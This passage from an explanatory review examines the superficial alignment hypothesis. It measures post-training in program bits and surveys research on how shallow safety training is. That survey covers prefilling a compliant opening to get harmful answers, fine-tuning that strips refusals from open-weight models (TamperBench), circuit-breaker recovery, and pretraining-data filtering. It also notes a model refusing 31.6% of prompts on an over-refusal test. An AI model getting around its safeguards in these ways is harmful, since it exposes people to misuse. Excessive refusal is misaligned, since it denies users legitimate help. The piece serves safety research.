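LIMA's training set of about 750,000 tokens can be measured the same way. Suppose LLaMA's loss on this text averages about 1.7 nats (2.5 bits) per token, a plausible value for a strong model reading edited English. The set then compresses to about 1.9 million bits, or 234 kilobytes. At 2 or 3 bits per token, it would be about 190 or 280 kilobytes. All three sizes are somewhat larger than the 151-kilobyte program, but around half a million times smaller than LLaMA's 65 billion weights stored at 16 bits each. At 2.5 bits per token, the 1,000-token URIAL prompt would take about 2,500 bits plus its script.

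The result hardest to reconcile with the hypothesis is SmolLM3's GSM8K score, which levelled off only at $5\times10^{10}$ bits, about 6.2 gigabytes. That is almost exactly the size of the model's 3 billion weights at 16 bits each, so the program was presumably a complete fine-tuned copy of the model. Such a copy doesn't need the pretrained model to run, so the experiment doesn't show that pretraining shortened the program needed to reach that score.

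The six-gigabyte figure is probably far too high, though. The fine-tuned copy came from training on the 395,000 mathematics examples, which the researchers put at about $3\times10^7$ bits for SmolLM3. A program that stored those examples and repeated the same training run should end up with the same weights, at less than a thousandth of the length. The researchers' data programs used learning rates of $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-5}$, while the full-model runs used $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-6}$, which may be why none of the data programs did as well. The figure therefore reflects which programs the researchers tried more than what SmolLM3 needs.

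Adapter lengths are probably too high as well. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) trained adapters to memorise sequences of 64 random tokens, each sequence containing exactly 704 bits, and measured how much shorter the compressed sequences became. LoRA adapters stored 2 to 3.4 bits per trained number, whereas Vergara-Browne and colleagues count 16. This suggests that adapters could be described in fewer bits, though it doesn't prove that 3 bits per number would be enough for a useful one. In a separate experiment on three-digit addition, Tan and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning stored about three times as much information specific to its training examples as reinforcement learning did, at the same accuracy. Some of an adapter's length may therefore come from memorised examples that don't help with new questions.

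Vergara-Browne and colleagues also tried to shorten their programs by combining a few batches of data with a few trained numbers that set how strongly each batch changes each layer. This didn't improve the curves, and they say it is unclear whether the curves are already close to the best possible or the method was poor.

### Before and after post-training

To see what post-training changes, the researchers drew the same curves for randomly initialised, pretrained and post-trained versions of SmolLM3 and the smaller Olmo model. The best program for Olmo scored 1.1% on GSM8K with random weights and 67.6% with pretrained weights. On IFEval, the scores were 26.6% and 68.5%. The random-weights score may be higher on IFEval because nonsense can satisfy a rule such as "do not use commas".

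Post-training raised SmolLM3's best GSM8K score from 58.4% to 82.8%. It also shortened the programs needed to reach high scores. The pretrained 7-billion-parameter Olmo needed about $5\times10^6$ bits to reach its best score on GSM8K and $2.5\times10^7$ bits on IFEval. After post-training, programs longer than about $10^4$ bits barely improved its scores.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues define the information a model contains about a task as $C(T_\delta) - C(T_\delta\mid\theta)$, the amount by which the model shortens the program. They can't measure this, because nobody knows how to find short programs for school arithmetic without a model. But the unknown term cancels when one compares two versions of the same model:

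$$I(T_\delta;\theta_{\text{post}}) - I(T_\delta;\theta_{\text{pre}}) = C(T_\delta\mid\theta_{\text{pre}}) - C(T_\delta\mid\theta_{\text{post}})$$

For Olmo 7B on GSM8K at 67.6%, the right-hand side is about $5\times10^6$ bits, or 600 kilobytes. This is only a rough estimate, because both terms in the difference are upper bounds. Vergara-Browne and colleagues write in their lay summary for the conference that a short program "grounds the intuition that post-training does not add much new information". The 600 kilobytes are small compared with 24 terabytes of pretraining text, but they are about 99.8% of what the pretrained model still lacked at that score. Both comparisons are correct, so the result can be cited for or against the hypothesis.

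The shorter programs can't be attributed to post-training alone. The "pretrained" models are checkpoints from the end of the first stage of pretraining, so the comparison also includes a middle stage of training. For SmolLM3, that stage used 3.2 trillion tokens, about 85 times the 37.5 billion used in post-training. For Olmo 7B, it used 150 billion tokens, and post-training used 45 billion.

The researchers acknowledge that the post-training data also contained training material for both tests. A model already trained on GSM8K problems and IFEval rules will need only a short program to do well on them. To separate out this effect, the researchers added French translation and e-SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. They plot those curves but don't discuss them in the text.

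### Replies to three critics

Raghavendra and colleagues showed that mathematics scores keep rising with thousands of examples. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the hypothesis never required performance to level off. Their definition includes $\delta$ because some tasks may need an arbitrarily large amount of information to reach very high scores. They give Lambert the same reply, which is consistent with the hypothesis's original wording.

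The disagreement looks smaller when the critics' data is also measured in bits. The 395,000 examples take $3\times10^7$ bits, or about 76 bits each. At that rate, the 7,500 examples in Raghavendra and colleagues' largest mathematics set would take about 71 kilobytes. Their examples would probably need more bits each, because the 395,000-example set extends GSM8K's training problems and so is repetitive. Even at five times the rate, they would take about 350 kilobytes, which Vergara-Browne and colleagues would presumably still call small. Both groups accept that accuracy rises with thousands of examples, but they disagree about whether thousands count as few.

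The second reply concerns BitDelta, a 2024 method by Liu, Xiao and colleagues that compresses the difference between a pretrained and a fine-tuned model to about 1 bit per parameter. People had taken this as a sign that fine-tuning adds little information. But for SmolLM3, 1 bit per parameter is $3\times10^9$ bits, a hundred times the compressed size of the mathematics dataset. Vergara-Browne and colleagues write that such results "understate" the information fine-tuning adds, although their own comparison suggests that 1 bit per parameter overstates it. They are still right in their main point, that a small number of bits per parameter can add up to a long program.

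Chen and colleagues counted knowledge as superficial only if a retrained output layer could capture it. They took the tuned model's remaining advantage in mathematics and truthfulness as evidence of deeper knowledge, and added that the retrained layer could never match the tuned model's probabilities exactly. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no reason to restrict superficial knowledge to what a linear layer can read. When they trained only the output layer of Olmo 7B, the resulting programs were long and scored well below the best programs of similar length. A full set of output weights stores information inefficiently. Llama 2 7B's would take 262 megabytes at 16 bits per weight, about 1,700 times the size of the 151-kilobyte program.

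This answers the claim that mathematics needs a large change. It doesn't address Chen and colleagues' question of where in the model the change happens, since a short program can still alter processing in the early layers. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, shows that this can happen in practice. He compared six open base models with their post-trained versions on judging whether a German text was written by a person or an AI and whether a statement is true. For each task, he trained simple classifiers on the models' internal states and compared them with the models' own answers.

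For true and false statements, the classifiers were right almost every time in every model. Several base models didn't use this information when answering questions about negated statements, and post-training fixed this. In the authorship judgments, post-training on average made the answers worse at separating human from AI texts. In the two models whose developers had published intermediate checkpoints, the weights responsible for this were in the early layers. Adding 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of news texts to the fine-tuning data improved the answers on newspaper and textbook passages but reversed them on chat messages.

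Laubrock considers his results on text representation largely consistent with the superficial alignment hypothesis, but says the change isn't superficial in the sense of affecting only the last stages of processing.

### Free libraries and undefined thresholds

Leaving library code out of a program's length is convenient and doesn't distort comparisons between methods, because they all use similar libraries. It matters more for a claim such as "545 bytes are enough". The researchers prove that changing the programming language or the set of excluded libraries changes a task's complexity by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the task. But the constant can be as large as the code that one system has and the other lacks. The libraries that run language models contain megabytes of code, so the constant could be far larger than a 545-byte program. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov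 Complexity* (2026) describes the same weakness in theories of simplicity based on program length, where choosing the right language can make almost anything look simple on finite data.

The researchers know that someone could hide a whole program in a library, but say they didn't. Their most unusual dependency was gptzip, which does arithmetic coding with language models.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) argues for giving programs access to much more, a snapshot of the World Wide Web from which short commands can download packages, repositories and datasets. That suits a general theory of learning, since people do start from what already exists. It doesn't suit a test of this hypothesis, because a program could download a finished assistant in one line. School arithmetic would then no longer count as a complex task, with or without a pretrained model, and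 the hypothesis is only about complex tasks. Vergara-Browne and colleagues' rule gives programs access to some existing resources but not all. This is a sensible convention, but the measured lengths depend on it.

These definitions don't limit running time, which causes a similar problem. A short program could play perfect chess by searching every possible line of play, given an enormous amount of time, so chess counts as low complexity even though people find it hard. Vergara-Browne and colleagues picked tasks whose complexity is plausibly high, but they couldn't measure it.

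The restated claim also has no numbers in it. The researchers say there seems to be no principled way to choose the $b$ and $\delta$ that would count as superficial, so they publish the whole curve and leave the choice open. That is honest, but the verdict depends on the choice:

| Maximum program length | Required score | Outcome for the pretrained models |
|---|---|---|
| $10^5$ bits (12.5 kilobytes) | close to the model's own best | no program found for SmolLM3 or Olmo 7B |
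| $10^7$ bits (1.25 megabytes) | 67.6% on GSM8K | Olmo 7B succeeds |
| any length tried | 82.8% on GSM8K, as after post-training | no program found for SmolLM3 |

At worst, experiments like these fail to find a short program. That doesn't prove none exists, because the experiments only give upper bounds on program length. A supporter of the hypothesis could always respond that the researchers hadn't searched hard enough.

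Some tasks do have a provable minimum, though. Suppose the task is to recall 100,000 new telephone numbers, each with seven random digits. Each number contains about 23 bits of information, and random digits can't be compressed, so any program that recalls them all correctly needs about 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes, whichever pretrained model it uses. Recalling news from after the pretraining cutoff is less extreme, since a model can guess some of it. The restated hypothesis would be false if most useful tasks were like the telephone numbers. But it covers only "many" tasks, and ordinary pretraining text does prepare a model for mathematics, translation and instruction following. Proper tests would fix $b$ and $\delta$ in advance and include tasks chosen because pretraining probably doesn't cover them.

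### Three models and the effect of size

Program length offers another way to ask whether larger models need less adaptation. These are the GSM8K scores that Vergara-Browne and colleagues report for the pretrained models, with the length of the program that reached them:

| Model | Score | Program length in bits |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 58.4% | about $5\times10^{10}$ |
| Olmo 3 7B | 67.6% | about $5\times10^6$ |
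| Olmo 3 32B | 72.2% | 4,358 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 78.4% | about $1.2\times10^6$ |

The largest model passed the 7-billion-parameter model's best score with a program more than a thousand times shorter, which fits other evidence that larger models need less adaptation to reach a fixed score. The factor of a thousand is inflated because it compares the models at the smaller one's best score. The smaller model needs a much longer program to gain its last few points, while the larger one can still gain points with little added length. At a score of 50%, the ratio might be much smaller.

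Three models are too few to fit an exponent, and only two are from the same family. SmolLM3 comes from a different developer, was pretrained on different data, and has the doubtful six-gigabyte figure, so its row should count for little.

Measuring in bits also favours larger models in a way that counting examples doesn't, because a larger model usually predicts text better and so compresses the same hundred training examples into fewer bits. It could therefore have a shorter program than a small model but need just as many examples, which would not reduce the work of collecting and checking them. To separate better compression from a reduced need for examples, the researchers would have to report both the number of examples and the number of bits at each model size, ideally for a family of models with the same pretraining data.

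## Is safety training superficial?

Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, whereas most post-training is meant to make a model better at something. That makes it a useful test of the superficial alignment hypothesis. If fine-tuning mostly selects from what pretraining taught, a model that refuses to explain how to burgle a house would still be able to explain it. If safety training instead removes that ability, later training shouldn't easily restore it.

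Some results suggest that safety training selects among behaviours a model already has. LIMA responded safely to 80% of sensitive test prompts with 13 refusals in its training data, and Chen and colleagues matched a chat model's gains on toxic prompts by retraining only the output layer. But those tests measured only how the models responded, so they don't show what the models could still write.

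### Fulfil or refuse

Li and Kim (2026), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, proposed a version of the hypothesis for safety alone. They suggest that when a model can and does carry out malicious requests, safety training teaches it to choose the correct "reasoning direction" (fulfil or refuse the request) and gives it a simple way to refuse, with a few standard wordings in reserve. They treat this choice as a yes-or-no classification and expect a small number of components to be enough for it.

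This version is narrower than the one in LIMA and easier to test. It assumes that the model already has the necessary knowledge and reasoning, which rules out lack of ability as an explanation when the model fails to refuse. The hypothesis doesn't settle whether the harmful ability survives safety training.

Li and Kim thought that no sample of answers could cover everything a model might write, so they examined models' internal states. They gave models a malicious request in three forms: alone, followed by the beginning of a refusal, and followed by the beginning of a compliant answer. The internal state for the request alone was closer to the refusal version in safety-trained models and closer to the compliant version in models without safety training. In safety-trained models, it was closer to the refusal version in every layer, including the early ones, so the change is not superficial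 in the sense of being confined to the last layers.

These distances suggest whether a model leans toward answering or refusing when it reads a request. They don't show that this tendency causes the refusal, and Li and Kim acknowledge that the distances miss some of what safety training changes.

To find the components responsible for safety, Li and Kim removed groups of units (mainly neurons and input channels) and checked whether safety or general usefulness suffered. Only 1.3% to 1.4% of units served safety alone. The rest served usefulness, neither, or both. Fine-tuning a model for a new task tends to repurpose the safety units and the mixed units that serve both purposes, which would explain why refusals weaken. Freezing the safety units and the most important mixed units, 7.5% of the components in total, largely preserved the refusals.

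Protecting safety took more than five times as many units as there are exclusive safety units. Even 1.4% of the units in a 7-billion-parameter model would hold about 100 million weights, if weights were spread evenly across units. By comparison, 13 numbers were enough to improve mathematics scores in the reinforcement learning experiments.

Li and Kim also found that at least 20% of the parameters in LLaMA 7B were redundant. They trained only those parameters and reported that the model became safe without losing general performance. They tested this only with supervised fine-tuning, so it may not hold for reinforcement learning.

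Freezing helped little in an earlier study, *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024). Freezing safety-critical neurons preserved safety only when more than half of the neurons were frozen and the later fine-tuning used ten examples. The paper suggests that fine-tuning creates new routes around the frozen neurons. Li and Kim froze mixed units as well, which may explain their better result, but the two studies also identified units differently.

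Other evidence casts doubt on the idea that refusal has a single location in a model. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) cites one study that traced refusal to a single direction in a model's internal activity and another that found several directions. According to *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026), how refusal is distributed inside a model depends on the post-training method, and none of the methods it compares produces a model that is robust, useful and easy to correct at once. A model trained with one of these methods refused 31.6% of the prompts in a test for excessive refusal. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, reasonably argues that localised components support the idea that some refusal behaviour is modular, but don't show that safety as a whole is a filter added at the end.

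### The first few tokens

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found a different kind of shallowness, in which safety training mostly changes how an answer begins. On 330 harmful instructions, Llama 2 7B Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time.

They first tested the effect of such an opening by itself. Without it, the base version of Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. When the researchers began its answer with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. For Google's Gemma 7B, the same words cut the base model's rate from 85.4% to 1.0%. Text that begins with a refusal usually continues as one, and the models had presumably learned this in pretraining.

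The tuned model must also have learned when to use a refusal opening, since a model that began every answer with one would be safe but useless. Li and Kim describe this choice as a yes-or-no decision.

To see where tuned and base models differ, Qi and colleagues paired each instruction with a harmful answer and compared the two models' predictions at every token of it. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

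$$D_k=\sum_w p_{\text{tuned}}(w\mid x,y_{<k})\,\ln\frac{p_{\text{tuned}}(w\mid x,y_{<k})}{p_{\text{base}}(w\mid x,y_{<k})}$$

Here $x$ is the instruction, $y_{<k}$ is the harmful answer up to position $k$, and $w$ runs over the possible next tokens. As a made-up example, suppose the first token can only be one that begins a refusal or one that begins to comply. If the tuned model assigns the refusal a probability of 0.98 and the base model assigns it 0.02, the divergence is about 3.7 nats. If ten tokens later the tuned model assigns the harmful continuation 0.85 and the base model assigns it 0.9, the divergence is only about 0.01 nats.

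In both the Llama and Gemma pairs, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. As in the token-shift test, the two models mostly agree once the opening is fixed, but here the tuned model is continuing an answer that has started badly. This is a serious safety weakness, because if anything makes an answer start with compliance, little remains to stop the model from continuing it. When answers started this way, Llama 2 7B Chat's rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50%.

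Qi and colleagues attribute this to how developers train models. People who write example answers don't naturally write one that starts to help with a crime and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so training has nothing to penalise later in the answer. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) offers a related explanation, that shallow safety training follows naturally from a model's tendency to stay consistent with the text it has already produced.

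A model that has started to comply with a harmful request may still have information that its answer is harmful, without using that information to stop. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a harmful answer becomes easier to detect in the model's internal state as it gets longer, but only at special tokens, such as those that mark the start of the assistant's turn. The signal is much weaker at the ordinary words of the answer.

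### Teaching a model to recover

The remedy that Qi and colleagues tried follows from their explanation. They wrote 256 training examples, each with a harmful instruction, a harmful answer and a refusal. In half of the training samples the model learned to refuse straight away. In the rest it saw between 1 and 100 tokens of the harmful answer and learned to break off and refuse. They mixed these with ordinary instructions, answered by the original model, so that it wouldn't change how it treats harmless requests. The training loss was

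$$0.2\;\mathbb{E}\big[-\ln p(r\mid x,h_{\le k})\big]+0.8\;\mathbb{E}\big[-\ln p(y'\mid x')\big]$$

where $r$ is the refusal, $h_{\le k}$ is the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer, and $x'$ and $y'$ are an ordinary instruction and its answer.

The new training made Llama 2 7B Chat much more resistant to attack. When an answer had already begun harmfully, the original model continued it harmfully in 42% to 57% of cases, depending on how much had been written. The retrained model did so in 2.8% to 4.5%. The success rates of two other kinds of attack fell from 36.5–84.3% to 1.0–19.0%. On AlpacaEval, the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%.

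So a few hundred examples changed how a model behaves deep into its answers, which fits the corollary that small datasets can be enough. But the model had already gone through its developer's full safety training, and the examples may have worked by extending refusal behavior it learned during that training.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) similarly deepened alignment by presenting preference data in stages. Its measure of how strongly training suppresses unsafe text at positions 20 to 100 rose from 3.3 to 9.0, averaged over three models. In *Safety Alignment Can Be Not Superficial With Explicit Safety Signals*, Li and Kim (2025) blame shallow alignment on the assumption that models will implicitly learn to choose between fulfilling and refusing a request. They argue that safety training should teach models to make this choice again at every step.

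### When training continues

A model that can recover after starting a harmful answer is safer in use, but further training can still weaken its safety, even when the purpose is harmless. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat to summarise conversations, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 23.4%, although the summaries could not have taught it to help with crimes. Gemma hardly changed under the same training (1.8% to 2.0%), so the effect depends on the model.

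They then added a penalty that kept the predictions for the first five tokens close to those of the original model. With the penalty, the harmful rate after the summary training was 3.2%, and the summaries were nearly as good, scoring 50.1 instead of 51.7. On school mathematics, the penalty lowered Llama's accuracy by about 4 points but did not lower Gemma's. The penalty also worked when the training data was deliberately harmful. A company that fine-tunes models for its customers could use this method, but someone who has the weights can leave the penalty out.

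*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested durability in that harder setting by trying to remove the refusals of 21 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, while keeping each model's general knowledge score within 10% of its original value. It scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more harmful answers. Every model, including five versions with added defences, reached at least 0.74 under some form of modification. The best defence lowered the highest score by 0.12, but the defended model's knowledge score was only about 0.18 before any attack, compared with 0.45 for the ordinary version.

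Defences did somewhat better against a weakened attack. With careful tuning, one cut the score on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model from 0.56 to 0.07. None withstood the full-strength attack. In preliminary tests, models with 32 and 70 billion parameters were about as easy to modify as their 8-billion-parameter relatives. The tests didn't measure how much data each size needed, so they don't show whether larger models stop refusing after less training.

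If safety training removed harmful abilities, a post-trained model should be harder to turn harmful than its base version. In the Qwen3 family, the post-trained models were slightly harder to turn harmful. After malicious modification, the 4-billion-parameter post-trained model averaged 0.76 and its base version 0.84. In the Llama 3 family, the post-trained models scored higher than the base ones, apparently because post-training had made them more capable in general, so they wrote better answers to harmful requests too.

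These scores reward answers that are compliant, specific and convincing, but such answers can still be incorrect, as the models that imitated ChatGPT showed.

### Leaving the knowledge out

The alternative is to prevent a model from learning dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. For some models, they first filtered out documents about biology that could be misused. A list of keywords flagged suspect documents, and in one version of the filter a small classifier then checked some of them. The stronger filter removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents. They tested the models on multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge but are not dangerous themselves.

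The filtered models did much worse on these questions and showed no loss in unrelated abilities. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of the relevant biology, more than ten times what the safeguards added after training withstood. O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute, whose staff took part in the study, mentions similar results from Anthropic on filtering.

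O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material, to an unfiltered model. At first this suppressed the biology answers about as well as filtering did. They then trained both kinds of model on Wikipedia text unrelated to the questions. The circuit-broken model quickly began answering again, but the filtered models did not. The Wikipedia text is very unlikely to have taught the answers, so the circuit-broken model must have kept the knowledge. The paper opens by quoting Jain and colleagues, who had called this kind of change a "wrapper" around abilities that remain underneath.

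This supports the hypothesis, at least for one kind of knowledge and one size of model. Filtering pretraining data has worked less well for tendencies such as toxicity. Models pretrained without toxic text were not consistently harder to make harmful, and some were easier to manipulate through prompts. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because facts come from a small, identifiable set of documents, while toxicity or a willingness to comply can emerge without any precise knowledge.

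### Judging a model with public weights

A company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor requests, filter answers and withdraw the model. Once the weights are public, anyone can modify them, and nobody can recall the copies. The released version's refusal rate therefore describes what an ordinary user will get, but the model may be capable of much more harm than that rate suggests. A low rate of harmful answers is still worth having, because most users never alter the weights.

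Testing the raw base model isn't a sufficient correction. Before any modification, the base version of Mistral 7B scored 0.31 on the harmful requests and the instruction-tuned version scored 0.64. Hossain and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the base model's poor instruction following. A base model may score low only because the test hasn't brought out its abilities, as in the experiments where base models needed 128 attempts to show what they could solve. A better estimate would come from testing, before release, a version trained to be as useful as possible without the refusals.

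Even that gives only a lower bound, because someone may later find a better way to draw the abilities out. O'Brien and colleagues note that several researchers would count resistance to many kinds of tampering as strong evidence that a model lacks an ability. Their filtered models did well by that standard, but only on questions they had to answer from memory. When the question came with a passage containing the answer, the filtered models used it about as well as unfiltered ones. Filtering had removed particular facts but left the general ability to read a technical text and apply it.
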